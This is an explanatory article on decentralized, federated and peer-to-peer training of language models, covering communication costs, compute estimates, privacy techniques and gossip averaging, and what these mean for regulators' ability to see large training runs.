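# Decentralized and peer-to-peer machine learning, and what it means for the oversight of training compute

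## What does it mean to train a model without a central coordinator?

Decentralized machine learning means training one model on machines that are in different places, often belong to different people and, in the strictest form, work without a central coordinator. A company training a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, usually gathers thousands of specialized chips (GPUs) in a datacenter, connects them with very fast cables and runs the whole job itself. Since about 2020, some researchers and startups have tried to do the same work with scattered chips that exchange their results over the internet.

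Regulators care about decentralized training because large training runs have been easy to see when they took place in a few large buildings owned by a few companies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on internet training staying far behind the frontier, meaning the most capable current models and the scale of their training. Some laws also attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and these laws are easier to enforce when someone can identify the building where the training took place.

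### One training step

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, together with fixed rules for using them to guess the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training starts with more or less random parameters and improves them in small steps.

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a manual from a company that hosts open models, divides a step into three parts. In the forward pass the model makes its guesses on a batch of text. In the backward pass the software works back from the errors, layer by layer, to the gradient, which gives for each parameter the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Then a routine known as the optimizer changes the parameters accordingly. The simplest version of that update is

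$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $g$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for a small number, the learning rate, that sets how far to move. (By mathematical convention $g$ points toward greater error, hence the minus sign.)

Recent language models typically use batches of 4 to 60 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which Epoch AI counts as about 235,000 updates. Each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so machines can't compute different updates at the same time, but they can split the work within each one.

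### Why the chips must keep exchanging results

Chips have to share the work of training a large model because one chip has far too little memory. Hugging Face estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model's parameters, gradients and optimizer records take up about 1,120 gigabytes. An H100, the Nvidia chip used to train many recent models, has 80 gigabytes of memory.

The commonest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Every node (one participant's machine, or a group of machines in one place) holds the whole model, and each trains on a different part of the batch. With $K$ nodes this yields $K$ different gradients, and before anyone updates anything the nodes average them:

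$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k$$

If the shares are equal, the average is the gradient that a single machine would have computed from the entire batch. Every node then makes the same update, so the copies remain identical. Without averaging, the $K$ copies would diverge because each would be updated using only its own share of the data.

All-reduce is an operation that leaves every node with the average of all nodes' values. A common version arranges $K$ nodes in a ring and cuts the gradient into $K$ pieces. Each node adds its own values to the pieces as they travel round the ring, until every node holds the finished total for one piece. A second lap distributes the finished pieces to all the nodes. Every node sends $(K-1)/K$ of the gradient in each lap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the total for a gradient of size $M$ as $2\frac{K-1}{K}M$. This approaches $2M$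 as nodes are added but never exceeds it.

This procedure needs no server, but it does need every node to finish. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which describes a training cluster with 504 GPUs, warns that one slow machine stalls the entire job. Failures are routine at larger scale. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s. A company can tolerate these interruptions because it owns spare machines and can restart from its last saved copy.

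Home internet connections are also far slower than the links between machines in a cluster. In the 504-GPU cluster, each GPU has its own 400-gigabit-per-second network port to the other machines, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a newer system with links in the 800-gigabit class. Epoch AI's calculations use an upload speed of about 60 megabits per second for a typical home connection. This is close to the median fixed-line upload speed in the United States, which was 68.31 megabits per second in the first quarter of 2026, according to the speed-test data in IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. One 400-gigabit port therefore carries about as much as 6,700 home uploads.

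For a model with 72.7 billion parameters and gradients sent at 32 bits per number, an all-reduce moves about 4.7 trillion bits over each node's link. One datacenter port takes 12 seconds to move that much data, and a real cluster is faster because it uses many ports at once. The home connection takes 21.5 hours for each step, and training takes many thousands of steps. Epoch AI did the same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 and got eight days per update and roughly 5,000 years for the full run. It also found that a node with a home connection could synchronize a model of at most 600 million parameters in ten minutes.

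Engineers call a run "communication bound" when the exchange takes longer than the computing. *How to Scale Your Model* explains that extra chips shorten the computing but add communication, and past this point adding more is no longer worthwhile. Even in a far milder case than DeepSeek-V3, where a batch takes 4 seconds to compute and 60 seconds to synchronize, the chips do useful work only 6.25% of the time. Every internet run described below had to avoid this problem, mostly by sending much less data or sending it less often.

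### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. The written form "FLOPS" is ambiguous, so "10^18 FLOPS" may mean either a total or a speed.

For most language models there is a simple estimate:

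$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues set it out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The 6 comes from counting. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so that is 2. The backward pass has two jobs of the same size, as *TESSERA v2* (2026) shows for a single layer: one passes the error signal back to the layer before, the other finds the gradient for the layer's own parameters. That adds 2 and 2.

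Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report on a model of 72.7 billion parameters that volunteers and paid contributors trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. So

$$C \approx 6 \times (72.7\times10^{9}) \times (1.1\times10^{12}) \approx 4.8\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A single H100 at half its peak speed would need about 31 years for this.

The estimate leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in its context, which matters little unless the context is very long. For Covenant-72B, with a context of 2,048 tokens, including it would add around 2%. A much bigger error comes from counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. For these models, $N$ should count only the active parameters, as *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) does. According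 to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection's Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, while counting all of them gives $7.2\times10^{25}$, about 21 times too much.

The formula $6ND$ also appears in regulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers can estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act. Developers may use $6ND$, or they may multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way. In one of its worked examples, a language model with only a billion parameters is trained for 370,000 H100-hours, which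 comes to $6.5\times10^{23}$ FLOP. That is more than Covenant-72B took, so a model's size is a poor guide to its training compute.

Neither method depends on where the chips were. A run of $4.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP is the same size whether it took place in one data center or across fifty sites, and distributing the training does not reduce the number of operations it needs.

### One party or many

People use "distributed" and "decentralized" for two different arrangements. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, separate them using a grid based on how many locations hold the chips and how many parties contribute them.

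| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized training (xAI's Grok 3) | Multi-site training (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |
| **Many parties** | No known example | Decentralized training (INTELLECT-1) |

They call the top right corner "distributed training". "Multi-site training" is the safer label, because engineers have long used "distributed" for any training on several GPUs, which includes every large model.

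The two arrangements on the right share some techniques but little else. A company trains across several sites mainly because it cannot get enough electricity at one. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2025 drew well above 100 megawatts, and they cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Such a company can lease or build dedicated optical fiber between its sites, and it is still a single company that can be located. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect organized in 2024, joined machines on different continents over ordinary internet connections. The project's motives were closer to those of the open-source movement, namely letting more people take part in building AI and weakening the largest firms' hold on it.

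Neither axis of the grid measures coordination, although Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training as community-provided computing "without a central coordinating entity". INTELLECT-1 is in its corner of the grid because it had many contributors in many places, but it admitted only contributors from an approved list. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that no training protocol had become fully decentralized by 2025, and in their conference slides they describe the absence of a coordinator as "to be achieved".

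### Four things the word can mean

"Decentralized" can refer to where the chips are, who owns them, who combines the updates, or who may join. A system can be highly decentralized in one of these respects and barely in another. In federated learning, for example, phones or hospitals train locally on their own data, but a single server combines their updates.

Covenant-72B was the most open to new participants. It was permissionless, meaning that anyone who met the technical requirements could join without being on an approved list. Those requirements were steep, as contributors were expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. At least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run. In every round, however, a validator program scored the submitted updates and chose which would count, up to a maximum of 20. Participants exchanged updates through storage at Cloudflare, a commercial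 internet company, so they never needed to connect directly. Each participant did the final averaging on its own machines, but only over the updates the validator had selected.

The startup Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B in 2026 with 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer GPUs, but the run still had central components. No node held more than a slice of the model, and nodes with the same slice averaged their parameters among themselves. Avraham and colleagues write, "No single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster", but they also describe a single component, called the Authorizer, that checks each new node's software, decides which slice of the model it will work on, and controls how fast new nodes join. Pluralis itself hosted the services that monitored the run and saved copies of the model.

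Kryś and colleagues distinguish algorithmic centralization, in which the model's updates pass through one server, from operational centralization, in which an organizing layer assigns the work and monitors the machines. Pluralis-8B eliminated algorithmic centralization but kept much of the operational kind. A fully peer-to-peer network would have neither, since the nodes would start and coordinate every task themselves.

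| Run | Where the chips were | Who supplied them | Who combined the updates | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Several datacenters | One party | That party | Nobody else |
| INTELLECT-1 | Several continents | Up to 14 nodes at a time | The nodes, by all-reduce | Contributors on an approved list |
| Covenant-72B | Across the internet | At least 70 participants | Each participant, from one validator's selection | Anyone with the hardware |
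| Pluralis-8B | Across the internet | 330 contributor nodes and a few of the operator's | Nodes holding the same slice | Anyone the Authorizer's checks let through |

These runs can't be ranked from less to more decentralized. INTELLECT-1 restricted who could join, but its nodes averaged their updates without a validator. Covenant-72B let anyone join and added a validator to check their work, because a run that admits strangers needs some way to reject bad updates. A run that has vetted its members can mostly trust the updates they send.

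## How does federated learning train on data that stays where it is?

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to improve phone features such as next-word prediction, using what people actually type. That text includes passwords and private messages, which are good reasons not to collect it. Public text such as Wikipedia is a poor substitute because it reads quite differently.

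### Federated averaging

The algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients (the phones or organizations taking part) and sends them the current parameters. Each client trains on its own data for a fixed number of passes and returns the parameters it ends with. The server then averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta^{k}_{t+1}$$

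Here $\theta^{k}_{t+1}$ is what client $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is its number of training examples, and $n$ is the total across all clients in the round.

Suppose the model has a single parameter. A client with 100 examples ends at 2.0 and a client with 300 examples ends at 4.0. The server sets

$$\tfrac{100}{400}\times 2.0 + \tfrac{300}{400}\times 4.0 = 3.5$$

and sends 3.5 out at the start of the next round. A plain average would give 3.0, and each of the smaller client's examples would count three times as much as each of the larger client's.

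In federated averaging, clients take many gradient steps between exchanges. If each client took only one step, on all its data, this would be the data parallelism of an ordinary cluster. With $E$ passes over the data and batches of $B$ examples, client $k$ takes $E n_k/B$ steps. Five passes with batches of ten would give the two clients above 50 and 150 steps. Phones have spare computing power but slow uploads (McMahan and colleagues assume one megabyte per second or less), so it makes sense for them to compute more locally and communicate less. In their experiments, the extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

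Averaging two neural networks can fail, because they can do the same job with very different parameters, and a network halfway between them may do it badly. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of small digit-recognition networks, training each network on its own 600 images for 240 updates. The average performed poorly when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. In federated averaging, the server gives all clients the same starting point by sending them the same model at the beginning of each round.

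### Phones and institutions

Phones are numerous and unreliable. They typically take part only while plugged in, charged and on unmetered wi-fi, and each joins only a few rounds a day. Some never reply, and some send back corrupted results. The timing can also skew the data, since American and British English speakers tend to charge their phones at different hours. McMahan and colleagues left most of these problems out of their experiments, which used a fixed set of clients with fixed data.

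A group of hospitals or universities, which engineers call a "cross-silo" arrangement, is easier to manage than a network of phones. There may be fewer than ten members, with good hardware and stable connections, and the same ones can take part in every round. But losing a member matters much more than losing a phone, because the loss of one hospital out of five could remove an entire patient population from the training data.

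### Why unlike data pull a model apart

Clients rarely have similar data. One person texts in Hindi and another in English, and one hospital treats mostly children. During a long stretch of local training, each client's copy of the model shifts to fit that client's data, and the average of the copies may not be the best model for everyone.

In the two-client example, let the smaller client's average error be $9(\theta-2)^2$ and the larger client's $(\theta-4)^2$. Their best values are still 2.0 and 4.0, but the smaller client's error rises nine times as fast as the parameter moves away from its best value. If both clients train until they reach their own best values, the server gets 3.5 in every round. The value with the lowest average error over all 400 examples is 2.5, where the error is 2.25, compared with 5.25 at 3.5. The server misses it because it averages the clients' final values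 without accounting for how fast each client's error rises away from them.

One remedy, known as FedProx, adds a penalty to each client's error for straying from the model the server sent:

$$F_k(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_t\rVert^2$$

$F_k$ is the client's own error, $\theta_t$ is the server's model, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the pull. With $\mu = 18$ in the example, the smaller client moves halfway toward 2.0 in each round and the larger client moves a tenth of the way toward 4.0. The model now settles at 2.75, much closer to the best value. It converges more slowly, because each round closes only a fifth of the remaining gap to 2.75, whereas plain averaging reached its wrong answer in one round. Averaging more often also helps, but it uses more communication.

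Some of the trouble would remain even if all the data were in one place. Iacob, Sani and Lane (2025) describe "negative interference", in which code, biomedical text and casual conversation compete for a model's limited capacity and make one another's results worse. No averaging rule can fix this shortage of capacity. The paper's method, DEPT, decouples the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, from the rest of the model.

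### What updates reveal

The raw data stay with their holders, but each client computes its update from those data, and the update can reveal some of them. McMahan and colleagues give the simple example of a model whose input is a list of the words present in a text. The gradient is nonzero only for the words a user typed, so anyone who sees the gradient can identify those words.

Gradient inversion is the recovery of training data from gradients, and for some layers it takes only division. For example, a layer might compute $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and be trained on one example with inputs 3 and 5. If the error changes by 0.2 for each unit of change in the output, the gradients for $w_1$ and $w_2$ are $0.2\times3 = 0.6$ and $0.2\times5 = 1.0$, and the gradient for $b$ is 0.2. Dividing the first two by the third gives 3 and 5, the private inputs. With several examples in the batch, the division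 gives only a mixture of their inputs.

For a deeper network the attacker uses trial and error. They start with random made-up data $x'$ and labels $y'$, compute the gradient those would produce, and adjust them to reduce

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \ell(x',y';\theta) - g \rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ is the model's error and $g$ is the gradient the client sent. If the two gradients come to match closely, the made-up data may closely resemble the real data. The attack needs both the parameters and an individual client's gradient, and the server has both.

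Project Tapestry (2026), the reference document of a language-model project launched that year, cites *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) as a demonstration of this attack on gradients from single steps. The project's designers chose to exchange the total change in parameters after hundreds or thousands of steps, which they argue is less risky because it dilutes the signal from any one example. That is plausible, since an attacker would have to untangle many steps at once, but a model can still memorize a phone number that appears repeatedly during those steps.

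Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server while letting the server compute the total. In the example, each client would multiply its value by its number of examples, giving 200 and 1,200. The clients then agree on a secret random number, say 731. One client adds it and the other subtracts it, so the server receives 931 and 469. These add up to 1,400, and dividing by the 400 examples gives 3.5 as before. Real systems do this for every pair of clients and every parameter, and choose the random numbers so that a masked value on its own reveals nothing.

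This prevents the server from reading individual clients' updates, but it doesn't hide the average. With only two clients, either can subtract its own contribution to find the other's, so the method needs a larger group. It also needs extra messages, partly because the random numbers no longer cancel when a client drops out. Poisoned updates are also harder to detect when the server can't inspect them individually.

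Differential privacy deals with what the result itself reveals. A training procedure $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that one person's data can barely change the probability of any outcome, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceeding that limit. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ close to zero, an outcome with a 1% chance without someone's data has at most about a 2.7% chance with it. This limits what anyone can learn about that person, including an outsider who studies the finished model.

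To protect clients' privacy, engineers cap the size of each client's update and add random noise, which makes the model less accurate. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the number of clients. Suppose engineers cap each update to a million-parameter model at a length of 1, and add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each parameter's total. An update at the cap, spread evenly, changes each parameter by 0.001. With 10,000 phones, the noise in the average is 0.0001 per parameter. With four institutions, it is 0.25, far larger than the update.

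A small consortium therefore can't hide a whole institution's contribution this way without ruining the model. It can instead protect individual records by capping the gradients and adding noise to them during each institution's local training. That may be enough for a hospital that cares most about protecting single patients, but not for a company that regards its entire dataset as confidential.

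### From phone keyboards to language models

The main argument for federated language models is that they could train on private data. Kryś and colleagues list conversations, car telemetry and CCTV recordings among the data that owners hesitate to give to AI developers. They think decentralized training may have an advantage over ordinary training for such data, and that it could make cooperation between countries easier because no data would have to cross a border.

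*Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Cambridge and the federated learning startup Flower Labs, presents a complete system for training language models from scratch in this way. In each round, a server called the aggregator selects some clients at random and sends them the model. Each client trains it on a stream of its own data and returns the updated parameters. For each client, the aggregator computes the pseudo-gradient, which is the difference between the parameters before and after local training. It then averages these differences, giving each selected client equal weight regardless of how much data it has, and feeds the average into its own optimizer, which determines how far to move the shared model.

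The largest Photon model had 7 billion parameters. Sani and colleagues report that their models reached lower perplexity than centrally trained ones (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better), while the machines exchanged 64 to 512 times less data. They attribute part of this to combining small batches with very high learning rates. Central training with such small batches diverged unless they lowered the learning rate. The result is good evidence that federated training can work at 7 billion parameters, but weaker evidence about much larger models or about how well the models perform tasks.

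Photon is a system for institutions. The paper assumes that every participant can hold the whole model and has an average bandwidth of 2.5 gigabits per second, about 40 times the upload speed of a typical American home. Flower Labs (2025) later wrote that GPUs on links slower than 1 gigabit per second can usefully take part, and that Photon clients can combine their updates through a peer-to-peer protocol instead of a server.

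### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organizations, is trying to do this across national borders. On April 8, 2026, it announced Project Tapestry, which aims to let institutions and countries train an open model together while keeping control of their data (AI Alliance, 2026). Flower Labs is one of the partners. Each partner would also be free to build its own version of the shared model, adapted to its language and laws.

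Project Tapestry's reference document calls the method "consortium training" and rejects the label "federated learning", which its writers associate with phones, though they acknowledge that the algorithm is no different. The method is a form of cross-silo federated learning. A few large institutions train on their own data for long stretches, then send the resulting parameter changes to a central coordinator, which merges them and sends out a new model.

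The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page reports the project's first results, completed on September 1, 2026. Four sites, including BharatGen in India and Monash University in Australia, trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only parameters. In one test, halving the number of merges between sites while keeping the total amount of training the same made the result about a third worse. Drift between unlike clients would produce this effect. But this is a single comparison, and the loss could be much larger or smaller with other partners.

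Unequal hardware also caused trouble. The Indian site had more GPUs and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. The software worked, but each site's model gained little from the other's training. The project also tried further training on culturally specific text. The tuned model answered surveys about values differently, but its behavior in open-ended use did not change significantly.

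Everything larger is still a plan. The next stage, scheduled for September to November 2026, was meant to expand training from two nodes to many. Under the roadmap, the project would train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026, do larger runs in the first half of 2027, and begin a "frontier-scale effort" in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it can find the computing power, data and money.

The privacy protections are also unfinished. The technical website for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* assigns secure aggregation, differential privacy and the analysis of leaks from model updates to a working group that has yet to define the guarantees. Dean Wampler of IBM, who presented the design in New York in June, listed keeping the model from memorizing private data as one of the hard parts, according to the AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*. So far,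 the partners have an assurance that their files do not leave the building, but not that nobody can learn what the files contain.

### What the server's operator can see and stop

Tapestry's design has a central coordinator, although the AI Alliance describes it as training with "no single authority over the run". That description may become true of its governance. In Kryś and colleagues' terms, Tapestry is algorithmically centralized, and so is Photon when it uses its aggregator. The operator of a coordinator or aggregator normally knows which clients took part in each round and when they replied. If the clients also report how many tokens they processed, the operator can estimate the run's training compute with the usual $6ND$ formula. Secure aggregation would hide the contents of the clients' updates, but the operator would still know who sent them.

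Federated averaging does not require even that record. McMahan and colleagues point out that the server can average updates without knowing where they came from, so clients could send theirs through an anonymizing network such as Tor or through a trusted third party. A participant who wanted to avoid notice might do this, though an institution that has signed a consortium agreement has little reason to.

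The operator can also end the shared run by not sending out the next model, but clients keep the copies they already hold. During Tapestry's first tests, when one site lost its connection, the others kept training from the latest update they had received. A client cut off permanently could do the same, but only with its own data and chips.

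## How can machines agree on one model when there is no server?

In peer-to-peer learning, nodes send their parameters directly to one another, and each node usually exchanges with only a few others at a time. They have to reach a common average without any single machine computing it. Most methods do this by gossip averaging, in which each node repeatedly replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbors'.

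### Gossip averaging

Suppose each of $n$ nodes holds one number, and let $x(t)$ be the list of these numbers after $t$ rounds. One round of gossip is

$$x(t+1) = W\,x(t)$$

where $W$ is a table of weights. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the weight node $i$ gives to node $j$'s value, and it is zero if the two have no link.

Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, list three conditions for the nodes to reach the average. Each row of $W$ must sum to 1, so that nodes that already agree stay in agreement. Each column must also sum to 1, which keeps the total, and therefore the average, unchanged. Third, repeated rounds must shrink any disagreement to zero. A network in two unconnected halves fails the third condition, and so do two nodes that swap values every round, because the difference between them never shrinks.

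Suppose four nodes in a ring hold the values 8, 0, 0 and 0. In each round, every node replaces its value with the average of its own and its two neighbors' values, each weighted 1/3. After one round the nodes hold 8/3, 8/3, 0 and 8/3, and after two they hold 8/3, 16/9, 16/9 and 16/9. The average across all four nodes stays at 2. The distance from that average (the square root of the summed squared differences) falls by a factor of three each round, from 6.93 to 2.31 to 0.77.

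That factor of three comes from the eigenvalues of $W$. An eigenvalue is the number by which one round multiplies a particular pattern of values. The pattern in which all nodes agree has eigenvalue 1, since averaging leaves it alone. If $\lambda$ is the largest of the other eigenvalues, ignoring signs, then for symmetric weights

$$\lVert x(t)-\bar{x}\rVert \le |\lambda|^t\,\lVert x(0)-\bar{x}\rVert$$

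where every entry of $\bar{x}$ is the average. The spectral gap is $1-|\lambda|$, and a larger gap means faster agreement. In the four-node ring $|\lambda|$ is 1/3, so the gap is 2/3.

With 100 nodes in the ring and the same weights,

$$\lambda = \frac{1+2\cos(2\pi/100)}{3} \approx 0.9987$$

and the gap is only about 0.0013. News of a difference on one side of the ring has to pass through dozens of nodes to reach the other side, and each of them dilutes it. Doubling the size of a large ring cuts the gap to about a quarter.

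With more links, the nodes agree much faster. If the 100 nodes form a 10-by-10 grid whose edges wrap around, each has four neighbors and the gap rises to 0.076. If every node exchanges models with every other node, one round gives the exact average, but each node has to send its model to 99 others.

Changing partners requires even less communication. Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026), in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, randomly pair the nodes anew each round. Their formulas imply that the expected squared distance from the average falls by about half per round, regardless of network size.

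| Network of 100 nodes | Partners per round | Rounds for disagreement to shrink threefold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring | 2 | About 835 at worst |
| Wrapped grid | 4 | About 14 at worst |
| Everyone with everyone | 99 | 1 (exact average) |
| New random pairs | 1 | About 3 on average |

Random pairing needs some coordination. All the nodes must use the same random draw, and any node must be able to connect to any other.

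### Training and averaging together

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, combined gossip with training in a method called decentralized stochastic gradient descent. At each step, node $i$ averages its parameters with its neighbors' and applies its own gradient:

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,\theta_j - \eta\, g_i$$

Node $i$ computes $g_i$ from its own data and its old parameters $\theta_i$, so it can do this while the neighbors' parameters are still arriving.

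Because the columns of $W$ sum to 1, the average of all the models moves by the average of all the gradients, as in ordinary data parallelism. But here each gradient is computed on a slightly different copy of the model, so averaging them only helps while the copies stay close.

The paper's convergence theorem bounds the average squared length of the gradient over $T$ steps by a quantity of order

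$$\frac{1}{T}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}$$

In a long run the second term dominates, and $n$ nodes then need about $1/n$ as many steps as one node to reach a given accuracy. Training with a central server converges at the same rate, but the server has to communicate with all $n$ nodes, while each node in a ring communicates with only two others.

The theorem assumes that gradients change smoothly with the parameters, that they vary by a limited amount within and between nodes, and that the spectral gap is above zero. It also concerns only the size of the gradient. A small gradient means that training has leveled off, which can happen even when the model is mediocre.

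A more practical weakness is that the speedup is guaranteed only for long runs. For a ring in which all nodes draw on the same data, the required number of steps grows as $n^9$, so doubling the number of nodes multiplies it by 512. If the nodes hold different data, it grows as $n^{13}$, and doubling multiplies it by 8,192.

Lian and colleagues thought these limits could be improved, and their experiments went much better than the limits suggest. They trained image classifiers on up to 112 GPUs, and the models improved about as fast per pass through the data as with centralized training. In elapsed time, the method was up to ten times faster than centralized training on slow networks but had no advantage on fast ones.

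In a ring of 16 machines, adding a link from each machine to the one farthest from it improved convergence. If every machine gives equal weight to itself and each of its neighbors, the extra link raises the spectral gap from 0.051 to 0.146. It also raised the bandwidth each machine needed from 22 to 33 megabytes per second.

### Network shape and unlike data

The spectral gap describes how quickly nodes agree, but faster agreement doesn't always improve training. Cagnasso and colleagues tested their method, GASLoC, on a language model with 134 million parameters. When nodes exchanged after every step, exchanging with two random partners gave a lower loss (prediction error on unseen text) than averaging with everyone. When nodes trained for 30 steps between exchanges, the shape of the network mattered more as the number of nodes grew. With 8 nodes, the final loss was 3.32 for a ring and 3.30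 for full averaging. With 32 nodes, it was 3.81 for a ring, 3.62 for two random partners and 3.53 for full averaging.

*SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Vogels and colleagues, who found that when all nodes have similar data, the gap can fail to predict how well decentralized training goes. This makes sense, since copies that differ a little can still produce useful gradients for one another.

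A small gap does much more harm when the nodes have different data. Suppose each of the four nodes in the ring has an error of $\tfrac12(\theta-c)^2$, where $c$ is its own best value, and these best values are 8, 0, 0 and 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the nodes' parameters settle at about 2.66, 1.86, 1.62 and 1.86. Their average is the correct 2, but no node holds that value, because the gradient steps pull the nodes apart as fast as the averaging brings them together.

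This is far worse in the 100-node ring. If the nodes' best values rise and fall smoothly once around the ring, the nodes keep about 99% of their differences and hardly learn from distant nodes. Lowering the learning rate to 0.001 reduces that to 43% but makes training much slower.

The GASLoC experiments avoid this difficulty because every node samples from the same collection of web text. That is realistic for a run on public data, but the results may not apply to hospitals or countries that each keep their own data.

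### Gossip methods for language models

In gossip learning, a node trains its model for a while and sends it to a random peer, which merges it with its own model and continues training. *NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, with pairs of nodes averaging their parameters every 50 steps. The model learned more slowly with this version than with the paper's own method, NoLoCo, which also pairs nodes at random but merges their models differently.

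In NoLoCo, node $i$ starts a stretch of local training from parameters $\phi_i$ and changes them by $\Delta_i$. It then exchanges both with a random partner $j$ and computes

$$v_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha v_i + \frac{\beta}{2}(\Delta_i+\Delta_j) - \frac{\gamma}{2}(\phi_i-\phi_j)$$

and moves from $\phi_i$ to $\phi_i + v_i^{\text{new}}$. The first term continues part of the node's previous move, a common device known as momentum. The second applies the pair's average change, and the third pulls the node toward its partner so that the copies don't drift apart. The settings $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ fix the strength of each.

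Kolehmainen and colleagues timed the method on 32 GPUs with artificially slowed connections. They compared it with fully synchronized training and with DiLoCo, in which all nodes average their models after a long stretch of local training. The table gives the average seconds per training step for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

| Connection speed | Fully synchronized | DiLoCo | NoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
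| 100 megabits per second | 5,368 | 61.8 | 15.3 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 549 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| 100 gigabits per second | 41.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The fourfold lead over DiLoCo at the slowest speed probably overstates NoLoCo's advantage. Both methods exchanged every 100 steps in the timing test, but NoLoCo exchanged every 50 in the main tests of model quality. Exchanging that often would double its communication and cut the lead to roughly twofold.

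NoLoCo's speed advantage over DiLoCo also depends on how DiLoCo does its averaging. Kolehmainen and colleagues explain the advantage by comparing NoLoCo with a tree all-reduce, which takes time that grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. In a ring all-reduce, each node sends less than two copies of the model, while a NoLoCo node sends two model-sized messages, $\phi_i$ and $\Delta_i$. Kolehmainen and colleagues acknowledge that the speedup comes from waiting less, since the amount of data is about the same.

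NoLoCo mostly performed slightly better than DiLoCo and worse than full synchronization. Its largest model, with 6.8 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 16.6 on web text, compared with 17.3 for DiLoCo and 15.7 for synchronized training. The gap from synchronized training was much larger for the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, where NoLoCo reached 23.4, DiLoCo 23.2 and synchronized training 18.8. The copies of the model became less alike early in training, then more alike as the learning rate fell. GASLoC still needs one global average at the end, because its final model is the average of all the copies.

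GASLoC also lets a node with a poor connection do less local training, so it is ready to exchange at the same time as the others. In a test with eight nodes, one of which had a tenth of the others' bandwidth, that node trained for 15 steps between exchanges while the rest trained for 30. The run reached a loss similar to DiLoCo's in considerably less time.

SPICE, published in November 2026, reduces the size of the messages. After each training step, a node sends only the parameters that have changed most, and it keeps a record of the changes it left out so that they count toward later messages. Because the messages are small, each node can send them to more partners. With 128 nodes, each sending about 3% of its parameters to 64 partners, a 134-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.23. Sending whole models to two partners gave 3.37, and full synchronization gave 3.17. These figures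 come from a simulator, which leaves out the difficulty of keeping 128 machines connected.

The same researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on eight nodes and reached a loss of 2.368, almost the same as the 2.362 reached with full synchronization. At every step, each node sent a quarter as many values as the model has parameters. With 16 bits per value, plus the labels that identify each parameter, each step's upload would take about 14 minutes on a 60-megabit-per-second home connection. Uploads for the full run of about 12,400 steps would take nearly four months. The method is therefore better suited to linking well-connected sites than homes.

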